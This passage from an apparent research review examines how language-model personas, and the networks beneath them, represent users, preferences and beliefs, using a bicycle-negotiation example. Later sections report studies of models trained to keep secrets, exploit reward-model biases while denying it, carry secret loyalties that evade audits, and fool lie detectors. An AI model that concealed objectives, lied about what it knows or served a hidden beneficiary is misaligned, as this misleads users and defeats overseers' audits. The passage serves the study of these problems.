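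A probe for the person being served would need carefully designed data. If some prompts read "you work for the seller" and others "you work for the buyer", a classifier using only word counts would be right every time, and a probe could not improve on it. Researchers could instead write "Ana has asked you to deal with Ben" and reveal only later which of them owns the bicycle for sale, with new names and roles in each conversation. A network would then have to combine the two facts to tell whether the assistant is working for the seller, and word counts alone would not be enough.

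The probe should probably also look for "my client" and "the other side" rather than for Ana and Ben. In Garg's reanalysis of a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 74 percent accurate, below the floor of 80 percent, when they classified each disc as black or white. They reached 99 percent when they classified the same discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A network that bargains for different people might likewise store a minimum price as "the lowest my client will take", and a probe trained to find "Ana's minimum" could miss it.

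### Why a probe does not identify an owner

Even if a probe successfully detected the principal in the network's activations, it would not show whether the Assistant or the network is tracking the principal, because the network computes whatever its characters know. The network needs information about Ana's age and goals to predict her next message as well as to write the Assistant's reply.

Where a probe reads the activations doesn't settle the matter either. Chen and colleagues' reading probes take the activations after a question about the user. This might seem closer to the Assistant's point of view, but the question itself may have prompted the network to combine the information. Their control probes take the activations while the network is still processing the user's text, when it could be using the information to predict that text, to prepare the Assistant's reply, or both.

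On the real conversations, the decoder identified users' gender correctly 47 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-70B. When the researchers asked the model directly, it was right 26 percent of the time in free answers and 6 percent in multiple choice. The network may have information that the Assistant lacks, or the Assistant may have a guess and decline to give it, since Choi and colleagues note that gender is a controversial thing to guess aloud. Researchers have also trained models to deny knowing a user's gender.

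The Assistant can also act on information that it doesn't mention. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that some frontier models become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. According to Holmov and colleagues, the models rarely mention this awareness. This silence doesn't show that the information belongs to anyone other than the Assistant, just as the estate agent's denial that a buyer's accent affected her doesn't show that it affected someone else. A better test would be to replace the Assistant with another character while leaving Ana's words unchanged.

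## What changes when the persona or the speaker changes

Suppose an estate agency replaces the agent handling a sale. The owner's minimum price stays in the file, where the new agent can read it, but the old agent's eagerness to get the owner a good deal leaves with her. Researchers can make a similar comparison with a language model by keeping the user's words the same, changing the character the network plays, and checking whether an internal representation changes too. They can also compare different speakers' turns within one conversation.

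A representation that stays the same when the persona changes probably belongs to processing that all personas share, while one that changes may belong to the persona's point of view. But researchers usually change the persona by adding a prompt, so they need to check that the new words alone didn't change the representation. They also need to measure which persona is active.

### The Assistant Axis

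Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built such a measure from their recordings of three models in 275 roles. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses in which the model had not taken on the role, and averaged the activations over the words of the rest. They did the same for the model's default behaviour and subtracted one average from the other:

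v = average for the default Assistant − average for the role-played characters

This direction is the *Assistant Axis*. The projection of an activation h onto it, written ⟨h, v⟩, is high when the model resembles its usual self and low when it resembles a bard or a ghost. Shifting activations along the axis also changes the model's behaviour. When Qwen 3 32B is prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answers that it is Qwen. When its activations were shifted away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

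Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep a model in character, with a method they call *activation capping*:

h becomes h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

τ is the minimum projection allowed, and v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the formula changes nothing. In two of the models, capping cut harmful responses to prompts that assign a harmful character by nearly 60 percent, without lowering scores on ability tests.

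In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Selling a bicycle is the sort of practical task with clear limits that kept the models there. Emotional disclosures were among the messages that moved them away, so Ben might shift Ana's assistant from its usual persona by telling it about his troubles.

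The axis measures how far a model is from its default, but shows little about what has replaced it. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon is more likely to go on to give harmful answers. A faithful agent and a dishonest one could have the same reading. On ordinary chats, the whole space of personas accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations, so most of what a network represents about a conversation, including much of what it represents about the user, could lie in other directions.

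### Is the persona active while the user is speaking?

Beckmann and Butlin used the axis in two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B. For the first, they took a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which the user gradually leads the model into the "Aura" character, which claims to be conscious. In one condition they let the model drift. In the other they capped its activations while it generated replies, but not while it processed the user's messages.

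As expected, the capped replies stayed near the Assistant end and the uncapped ones drifted away. But the readings on the user's messages were nearly identical in the two conditions throughout. Beckmann and Butlin infer that during the user's turns the network uses the axis to model the user, whatever persona it has been playing, and that the Assistant's region is active only while the model generates its own words. The operating-system view predicts this for the turns when Ben is typing.

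The match may have a simpler explanation. Beckmann and Butlin do not state whether the user's messages were identical in both conditions. If they were, the same network was processing the same text, and we should expect similar readings even if the axis has nothing to do with the user as a person and might, for example, just respond to mystical subject matter.

The result would still be informative if the user's messages did not vary with the replies. The network can attend to its earlier replies while it processes the user's message, and those replies differed between the conditions, so the experiment would show that the earlier persona has little effect on this direction during the user's turn. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the direction represents the user. If the messages did vary with the replies, the match would be more surprising but harder to interpret, because both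 the text and the persona would have changed.

Another of Lu and colleagues' results makes the simpler explanation more plausible. They used a separate model to summarize each user message, then used the summary to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The summaries explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the replies' positions, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far each reply had moved from the one before. Since the user's latest message so strongly affects where the model's own words fall on the axis, it may well be the main influence on the reading for the message itself.

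Lu and colleagues also built the axis from replies alone, so it is unclear what it measures on a user's words. Researchers could test this by having one user introduce himself as a librarian and another as a street magician, and then having both send an identical question about a bicycle. If the readings on that question differed in the way the two roles differ, the axis would be carrying information about the user that did not come from the question's wording.

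The persona might also be active during the user's turn in ways this axis does not capture. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes Anthropic research on the internal states a model could put into words. According to MindBlog (2026), this research found that post-training gives the network an Assistant's point of view, including empathy and discomfort, which is detectable even while the model is only reading a prompt. This finding is hard to reconcile with an Assistant that is entirely absent until it speaks.

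### Changing the persona through the cache

Beckmann and Butlin's second experiment examines how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had already become Aura. Without changing the transcript, they then shifted the stored keys and values by about 15 percent along the Assistant Axis, in 16 of the network's layers and only at the positions of the model's own words.

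When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, and the edited model always called itself a language model. Another model scored their answers to 12 further questions about experience, morality and safety on a scale from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (Aura). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

This is better evidence than the first experiment provided, because the words were certainly the same and only the stored activations differed. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a model reconstructs its persona at least partly by attending to its own earlier activations. But attention mixes the edited values into the activations of the new reply, so the edit may just steer that reply indirectly. Making the same edit to the stored activations for the user's words, or an equally large edit in a random direction, would help show whether the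 model's own past words have a special role.

The experiment matters for Ana because a proxy has to stay in its role. If her assistant accepted the task in its first message, the stored activations of that message could help keep the same persona in place when Ben makes an offer much later. But they may not carry the commitment to Ana. Researchers could use such an edit to replace the Assistant with a greedy dealer and see whether the dealer still holds out for 200 euros on her behalf.

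### Preferences that follow the persona

A greedy dealer would still need to know Ana's minimum, but would want something different from the sale. So it would help to be able to read what a persona wants as well as what it knows. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to do this in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

They repeatedly gave each model two tasks and let it choose which to do. From these choices they calculated a *utility* for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses the task over others. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activations x at the end of a message containing only that task:

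predicted utility = w · x + b

The list of weights w, which Gilg and colleagues call the *preference vector*, is a direction in the activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the real utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. As a baseline, they trained a similar probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents a text's content but does not choose between tasks. The baseline probe predicted the utilities less well.

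Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma an "evil" persona, a man named Damien Kross who enjoys other people's suffering. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and wrote a reply carrying out each request. They measured the preference vector at the end of each reply and subtracted the harmless reply's reading from the harmful one's.

| | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
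|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil prompt, the network scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, although it had previously scored them well below. The text encoder, given the same conversations with the evil prompt included, still scored the harmful tasks lower. The words of the prompt therefore do not adequately explain the reversal, at least as far as this encoder can represent them. A persona prompt for Aura did not cause a reversal. The most natural interpretation is that the evil persona uses the same direction as the Assistant to represent tasks as good, but likes different tasks.

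The reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the model's reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at either position, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. This shrinkage is much weaker evidence, because the text encoder's gap also shrank by about two thirds. Gilg and colleagues also acknowledge that other prompts can reverse the encoder's reading. An instruction to lie made it swap true and false statements.

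Steering gave clearer results in Gemma. Pushing one task's words along the preference vector and the other's in the opposite direction could move the chance of Gemma choosing the first task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. The same vector moved the choices of six other personas from about 5 to about 95 percent on average. It could even make Damien Kross choose a helpful task over a harmful one, so the vector does more than make a model obey its persona prompt. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen.

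### Is there a preference beneath all the personas?

Gilg and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one persona could predict the choices of another, using the Assistant and six other personas (Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Damien Kross). The evil persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have predicted them worse than chance. But the Assistant probe's predictions correlated with them at +0.24. For all 42 combinations of training and test persona, the probe did better than the similarity of the two personas' preferences would suggest.

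Different personas therefore seem to share part of the machinery for representing preferences, though they could do so without having any preferences in common. If the masked-shoggoth view is right, however, a probe might detect traces of the network's own goals.

Gilg and colleagues looked for a trace of the Assistant in the probes' errors. When they applied one persona's probe to another persona, its predictions leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. After they controlled for the tested persona's actual preferences, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and at 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they also controlled for the training persona's preferences, the mathematician's preferences fitted the remainder slightly better than the Assistant's did. So there was no sign that the probes were detecting an Assistant hidden under the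 other personas.

This is evidence against the idea that the network has preferences of its own that resemble the Assistant's and show up whatever character it plays. It is weaker evidence against the network having other goals, because a goal that rarely affected the choice between a poem and a mathematics problem would hardly appear in these utilities, even if it made a large difference to a negotiation.

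The sharing also has limits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Assistant's probe did better than the baseline on all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe did not work on the sadist (a correlation of −0.10), and the sadist's probe did not work on the Assistant (+0.05). Prompting a model to play a villain and training it to be one may change its preferences in quite different ways.

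### What liking a task has to do with Ana

In these experiments, the model chose what to do, and no user stood to gain or lose from the choice. A high reading on the preference vector would be neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on someone's behalf. An assistant might like haggling over bicycles without wanting Ana to get a good price. It might also find the job tedious and still do it faithfully, just as an estate agent who works only for the commission can be a good proxy.

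Gilg and colleagues found that the preference vector also follows preferences that a model has only just acquired, which brings the method closer to Ana's case, where the assistant has to adopt an aim during the conversation. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", tasks about cheese scored higher on the vector, and changes in the scores correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the models' choices. Changing one sentence about a character's interests in a ten-sentence biography usually moved the matching task to first place out of 50.

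Telling the persona to adore cheese gives it a taste of its own, whereas asking it to sell something for somebody gives it a reason that depends on another person. Researchers could test whether the vector registers this second kind of reason by measuring it on the sentence "The seller accepts 170 euros", once when the Assistant works for Ana and once when it works for Ben. A low reading for Ana and a high one for Ben would suggest that the network evaluates the outcome from its principal's side, but not that it does so because of the authorization.

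### Do beliefs follow the role as well?

If the persona determined everything the network represents, Ana's minimum might change or disappear along with the Assistant. Research on how networks represent truth gives some idea of how stable such facts are.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to simple yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations to the model and calculated a margin:

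margin = sum over all questions of ( score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer )

The margin is positive when the probe's direction still separates truth from falsehood the right way round, and negative when the direction has reversed. It became negative for questions about the model's own experience after a conversation in which the model had apparently come to claim consciousness, and for questions about chakras after a conversation on their spiritual power. The margin for basic science questions hardly changed.

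The most relevant conversation for Ana's case is an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After the first few turns, the readings reversed each time the speaker changed. The same network was processing a single transcript, so the representation evidently depended on whose turn it was. The readings changed much less after science-fiction stories, even when the story was about a conscious language model.

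Lampinen and colleagues interpret these reversals as role-play rather than as changes in the information stored in the network. They also note that they measured the activations after the model had been given an answer, which makes it difficult to check whether the representations affect the model's output.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found less change. They had Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model play 15 characters from the past. Among statements that are false today, they compared those the character would have believed with those the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have believed that an ether transmits light waves. They scored each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

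Training Llama on 300 in-character answers made it speak convincingly as the historical figure, but moved the character's false beliefs only 0.05 towards "true". A more thorough method of character training moved them by 0.12. Training that produced emergent misalignment had the largest effect, moving false statements that deny or praise historical atrocities by 0.28.

The researchers also had each model assert a false statement and then asked whether it was sure. After the lighter character training, Llama stood by the character's beliefs 14 percent of the time, often backing down while still speaking as the character. After the more thorough training, it stood by them 62 percent of the time. The misaligned model defended its falsehoods 56 percent of the time. Training can therefore change a model's statements much more than its representation of the facts, but thorough enough training can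 change both.

It is not clear why one team found reversals and the other only small shifts. The position of the reading is probably not the reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether they placed the statements in the user's turn or the model's own. The studies used different models, topics and probes. Lampinen and colleagues' most striking examples also concern a model's own consciousness, a topic on which the model's ordinary answers were already less reliable. But both teams found that a role can leave much of the network's general knowledge intact.

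In the bicycle example, this suggests a distinction between settled and disputed facts. Nobody in the conversation has a reason to deny that Ana set a minimum of 200 euros, so a network could represent that fact the same way whether the Assistant or Ben is speaking. But the Assistant and Ben disagree about whether the bicycle is worth 220 euros, so the reading for that claim might well reverse with every turn.

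Sturgeon and colleagues also found a practical difficulty in testing this. In the misaligned Llama model, the direction that separated true from false had moved a long way. Its cosine similarity to the original was about 0.58 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with about 0.97 after the lighter character training. They therefore trained a new probe for each model whose weights they had changed. If a probe for Ana's minimum stopped working after a change of persona, the network might have lost track of the minimum, or it might still be representing it in another direction.

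### What role-played characters keep from the Assistant

The studies of preferences and truth tested one direction at a time. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features out of tens of thousands. Researchers can interpret many of these features. The team applied the autoencoder to the small model Gemma-3-4B as the model replied to emotional messages in its default mode and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. They also had the model write stories.

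Many of the messages differed only in the prompt that assigned the character, so comparing them was close to a direct test of the persona's effect. Danilov and colleagues found that the characters kept many of the Assistant's features and added others for their own style and interests. One feature, which makes the model acknowledge the user's feelings and offer comfort, was active in at least 99.5 percent of the samples for the Assistant and for every character, including the dog. Most of the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost never active when the model wrote stories.

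One kind of attention to the user survives a change of character, at least when the character is a shallow role. This does not show that the network cares about the user whatever character it plays, because none of the four characters had any reason to be hostile, and a character could comfort a user and still sell her bicycle for too little. The contrast with stories is also less informative than it looks, because the person requesting a story expressed no feelings, so there was nobody to comfort.

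The method could also have missed a representation of the user that belonged to the network as a whole. Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in all settings, in order to focus on differences between them. They would therefore have discarded a feature that registered the user's distress in every setting, including stories.

Some of their other results bear on whether the Assistant is absent while the user speaks. They found four features that could make the Assistant interrupt a role and comment on how it would play the character. In multi-turn conversations, steering with these features had this effect only if it covered at least part of a user's turn. The network seems to partly determine during the user's turn who will answer, even if the Assistant Axis represents something else at that time.

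The user's feelings can also influence which character appears. Danilov and colleagues identified features that are active when the model is immersed in a character. One of them was active in nearly every sample for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 4 percent of samples for the default Assistant. When the user expressed stress, this rose to 23 percent, and the Assistant sometimes became theatrical. This change and the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in conversations with distressed users are what one would expect if the network contained a router, but also if it merely predicted what sort of character would talk to a distressed person. To support the router view, researchers would need to show that the changes of character reliably promote something.

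Emotions could in principle provide a more direct test of whose side a network takes. Gilg and colleagues mention that a team at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence what the model writes. Such readings help Ana only as far as they separate the speaker's feelings from the other party's. Ben's delight at paying 170 is bad news for her, and a representation of "delight" alone would not show whose delight it was.

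### Knowing Ana's minimum and wanting her to get it

The evidence so far suggests that a change of persona would affect whether a model values a user's aims more than whether it tracks her. Preferences follow the persona, at least in Gemma, where the same direction corresponds to a preference for harmless tasks in the Assistant and for harmful ones in Damien Kross. What a model treats as settled fact mostly stays the same when it takes on a role. By analogy, a model playing a greedy dealer should still have access to Ana's minimum, even though the dealer would not want her to get it.

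This is an inference. Gilg and colleagues measured preferences between tasks, and the research on truth concerned science, history and consciousness. None of these experiments measured both a fact about the user and the value of the user's aim in the same conversation, before and after a change of persona.

Such an experiment would need two probes, one for the seller's minimum and one for how good a proposed deal is. Researchers would take both readings with the Assistant working for Ana, with the Assistant working for Ben, and with a dealer working for himself. They would keep the two people's messages the same and retrain the probes when the persona changed. Suppose the minimum stayed at 200 throughout, but the value of selling at 170 went from bad to good when the Assistant switched from Ana to Ben. The network would then be keeping the facts about Ana separate from whose interests count.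 With the dealer, the reading of the deal should depend on whether he hoped to buy the bicycle himself or take a share of the price.

A change of persona could break the guidance condition for a proxy while leaving intact the information needed for the grasp condition. The network would still contain all the necessary information about Ana's instructions, but the character now speaking would have stopped acting on them for her. If the dealer instead went on valuing Ana's price as the Assistant had, that would be good evidence that something other than the persona had taken up her aim.

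## Models trained to hide what they know or whom they serve

When an assistant denies knowing a user's gender, researchers usually can't easily check the denial, because they have no independent record of what the network has inferred. They can instead train a model to keep a particular secret. Since they chose the secret, they can compare what the Assistant says about it with what the network's other output and activations reveal.

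### A secret about every user

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman and another to treat every user as a man. Each copy learned from 500 questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender. For example, the "female" model learned to recommend 18 mg of iron a day and the "male" model 8 mg. The users never stated their gender, so the models had to infer it from the answers. Another 150 examples taught the models to refuse when users asked about their own gender. The researchers added 75 more examples because the models kept confusing the user's gender with their own.

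After this training, the models answered that they had no information about the user's gender. But on 400 new two-choice questions whose answers depended on gender, they did about as well as the original Gemma did with the gender included in the question.

Cywiński and colleagues then had a smaller model act as an auditor and guess the gender from a single exchange. In the results below, that exchange was an attempt to make the audited model reveal its secret directly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

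| What the auditor had to go on | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50% |
| Also the words that a middle layer was leaning towards | 66% |
| Also descriptions of active sparse-autoencoder features | 87% |
| Also the model's ending to an Assistant reply that the researchers had begun | 95% |
| Also the model's ending to a user message that the researchers had begun | 98% |

With ordinary questions, the feature descriptions revealed the user's gender with 85 percent accuracy. Gender was therefore about as easy to read from the activations when the model denied knowing it as when it gave advice. Descriptions from the original Gemma were only 50 percent accurate, so the information came from the training.

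If the training taught the network to expect female users, it would write messages in which users mention being women, whether or not the Assistant knew their gender. The last row therefore doesn't establish that only the Assistant keeps the secret and that the network reveals it when writing as someone else. The model also revealed the secret almost as often in the Assistant's own turn, so the denial may depend more on how a reply begins than on who is speaking.

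Cywiński and colleagues trained another model to hint at a secret word but never say it. Having the model write as the user helped much less here, and the auditor found the word only 7 percent of the time. The training had suppressed the word itself, apparently no matter who was speaking, so a secret can be tied to something other than a persona.

The gender models also have no information about the particular user. The "female" model treats every user as a woman, including men. A third kind of model is closer to Ana's case. It follows a coded instruction that arrives with the user's question, and it refuses to disclose that instruction. The instruction changes between conversations, as a seller's minimum price would. When the model wrote as the user, the auditor's best guess at the instruction scored 97 out of 100 on average for similarity to the real one, compared with 13 without that text.

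### The hidden-objective audit

Cywiński and colleagues took the idea of looking in the user's turn from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. For that paper, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Developers often train assistants with a *reward model*, a program that scores their answers. This Claude learned to exploit fictional biases of reward models and to deny doing so. Because the biases were made up, nobody could recognize them from general knowledge. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective discovered it.

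The 2025 researchers also had the model write the user's side of the conversation. They suspected that training a model to keep a secret mainly affects what it says as the Assistant, so the secret might come out when it writes as a user. Later results partly support this but also suggest another explanation.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained models with 14 hidden behaviours. One model gave Anthropic researchers only praise and everyone else balanced feedback. An automated investigator rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When it could also have the model write users' messages in many settings, it succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on a version trained on example conversations. The invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to test how the model treated such people.

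These invented users did not confess to anything. They resembled the users in the training conversations, even though training had adjusted the weights only to improve predictions of the Assistant's messages. Learning how the Assistant should behave had evidently also changed what kind of user the network expected. The network holds this information about users and uses it outside the Assistant's turn, but that doesn't show that the Assistant lacks it.

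In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave the network a second character, an "honest persona" that reviewed the Assistant's replies. They used a public copy of the hidden-objective model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, which never admitted to exploiting the biases. To produce the honest persona, they trained a small set of additional weights that they could switch on after the Assistant had finished its reply.

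The honest persona flagged 96.6 percent of the replies that exploited a bias, compared with 46.1 percent for the original Llama, and correctly passed 95.3 percent of the others. In its written reviews, the honest persona often named the fictional bias, such as a supposed preference for answers that mention countries' populations. These details could not have come from the additional weights, because none of the examples used to train them contained the biases.

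So one character on a network can report something that another character on the same network denies. It is less clear whether the honest persona was reading the Assistant's thoughts, as Dietz and colleagues suggest it was. The network had learned the list of biases before the honest persona existed, so the persona could have spotted an irrelevant population figure just by reading the reply.

### Is anybody lying?

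A model trained to hide what it knows may not be portraying a liar. Marks and colleagues give an example in an appendix to their post on the persona selection model. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray an Alice who remembers the Olympics and pretends not to. Or it might portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would then be sincere, and Alice would never be asked. This second possibility is an instance of the router view, because the system deceives people even though neither character does.

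At least four explanations fit the gender models' denials. The Assistant may be lying, or the model may have switched to a less informed character. The Assistant may also be sincere while the network uses the information to shape its advice. Or training may have attached the denial to a kind of question, without any belief about whether it is true.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a model's false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. They tested the gender models on unfamiliar requests where gender mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as translations into a language that marks gender. Cywiński and colleagues' "female" model still assumed a male user 23 percent of the time, so it may have learned a habit for certain kinds of question more than a belief about its users.

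Cooney and colleagues therefore trained new models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and chose the feminine "allée". Asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew she was female and should deny it, then did so. On unfamiliar requests, the better pair of these models acted on the intended gender 78 percent of the time on average.

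This is the best evidence so far for a lying persona, because the knowledge and the decision to hide it appear in the same turn. But Cooney and colleagues trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so the models may have learned to write it without being guided by it. Also, Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a network treats written reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or only as useful scratch work.

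Lie detectors do not reliably expose secrets that training has instilled in a model. Cooney and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One detector asks the model whether it has just lied and applies a probe to its answer. Its typical score was 0.81 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.65 when training had instilled the secret. The scores of two other detectors fell from 0.85 to about 0.5.

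The trained models had written in their reasoning that they were hiding something. Unless that reasoning was meaningless, the models were lying and the detectors missed it, so a low score from one of these detectors is weak evidence that a denial is sincere. The first detector still scored 0.85 on models that kept the gender secret because of a prompt, which suggests that the training made the lies harder to detect.

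To help test the Alice and Bob explanation, a user could ask the "female" model to state the user's gender and recommend an amount of iron in a single sentence. If an uninformed character has taken over, the recommendation should suit a person of unknown gender. If the model denies knowing the gender but still recommends 18 mg, the explanation would require the character to change mid-sentence, which is much less plausible. The result still could not distinguish a lying Assistant from a sincere one whose advice the network influences.

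### Secret loyalties

A model can also conceal whom it serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Researchers on this subject call the actor the "principal", but "beneficiary" is more accurate here because the actor may never have authorized anything. The same paper mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

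In the most direct experiment, Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) trained three Qwen models of different sizes to favour one politician, whom they do not name. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help this politician, and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise.

The models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of the new conversations that called for it, but in at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. This selectivity depended on training examples in which the model refused to help other politicians. A model trained without them reacted to the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, or about 13 after a correction for false alarms. Most of these cases involved politicians from a similar part of the political spectrum, so that model seems to have learned loyalty to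 a type of politician rather than to one individual.

Auditors who did not know the politician's identity found nothing with any of five standard techniques, including having the model write the user's messages. Even when they knew it, no technique succeeded more than 17 percent of the time. These results contrast sharply with those for the gender secret, but the gender models use their secret in a wide range of conversations, whereas the loyal models are ordinary assistants until rare conditions are met. If the Alice and Bob explanation is right, the everyday Assistant might have no loyalty to confess, because a different character appears when those conditions are met. Lamerton and Roger examined only the models' output, so their results can't show whether the network represents the politician as someone to serve.

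The loyalty is easier to confirm once auditors suspect a particular politician. Lamerton and Roger told auditors everything about the behaviour but sometimes gave them the wrong politician's name. The tests produced loyal behaviour 18 percent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 percent for the others. The comparison is necessary because models without the loyalty training also sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

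Ana could face a milder version of this if her platform had trained its assistant to favour a certain bicycle dealer. The assistant might negotiate a fair price with Ben and every other buyer, and give way only to the dealer. To detect this, an auditor would have to repeat the same negotiation under different buyers' names. A clear difference in the results would show that the system distinguishes the dealer from other buyers and acts for his benefit, which is more than a probe for his name could show. Favouring him would not make the assistant his proxy, because he may know nothing about the arrangement.

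### From trained secrets to ordinary assistants

These experiments show that a model can reliably use a fact and still deny knowing it. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary assistants do so, because the researchers trained the models both to use the fact and to deny knowing it. Such training does not always produce the intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 7 of 13 models from the AuditBench collection passed a test of whether they clearly showed the hidden behaviour they were trained to have.

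The secrets may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training tends to leave obvious traces in a network's activations. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues did not mix unrelated conversations into the training data, which made the methods that read activations look unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that concerning behaviour could be harder to audit when it emerges more gradually and without anyone intending it.

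Ordinary training could still teach an assistant to hide what it knows. Marks and colleagues consider developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. If the developers reward it for claiming to have no instructions, the persona selection model predicts that the Assistant will become more willing to lie in general, because a liar would make that claim. Marks and colleagues recommend rewarding it for saying that it can't share its instructions.

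The same choice arises when Ben asks for Ana's minimum. The assistant can keep her secret honestly by saying "I can't tell you that", as a human agent would. If a platform trained it to say "I don't know" instead, the result might be an Assistant that lies, or a network that switches to a character who doesn't know the minimum whenever a buyer asks. Ben would get the same answer either way, but only the lying Assistant would still have Ana's instructions in mind.

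## Which candidate could hold the intention to act for someone

An Assistant that has Ana's instructions in mind may still not intend to carry them out. The belief that Ana wants 200 euros describes the world, whereas an intention to get her 200 euros is meant to change it. In a 2025 paper, *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asked whether language models have states that guide action in this way. He explained his answer in an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Iwan Williams*.

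### Planning a rhyme

Williams looks for five marks of an intention, drawing partly on the philosopher Michael Bratman. An intention directs behaviour towards a goal. It can be about something far off, such as next summer's holiday, and it can leave details open, as when someone intends to find a well-paid job. It commits a person to one course of action, whereas desires can conflict. It also shapes further plans, since someone who intends to meet a friend for lunch can't sensibly plan to be out of town that day.

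One of his examples is Claude's couplet about the carrot, in which a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the line ending in that word. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that Lindsey and colleagues tested such features by suppressing the planned word at the line break and injecting a different one. The injected word appeared in Claude's next line in 70 percent of 25 poems. The same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

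Williams thinks the evidence for planning is fairly strong here, because "rabbit" also influenced the words before it. He is less sure that the feature has the function of directing behaviour. It helps cause the word, but a network in pre-training only learns to predict text that others have written, so this effect could be a by-product. The case for such a function is stronger after post-training that rewards text the network has generated.

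Commitment is the weakest of the five marks. A person who intends to go to Denmark on holiday has stopped considering Thailand, but features for "habit" and "grab it" were active alongside "rabbit", and all of them influenced the line. Because software samples each word according to its probability, the same prompt could end in "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on others.

A network bargaining for Ana might likewise have "hold out for 200" and "take 180" active together, and chance would determine which one Ben read. This matters less in a negotiation than in a single line of verse. Once "I can't go below 200" is in the transcript, it influences every later reply, so a commitment could form over the conversation even if no single forward pass contained one. That commitment still might not last, because the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied often abandoned their roles.

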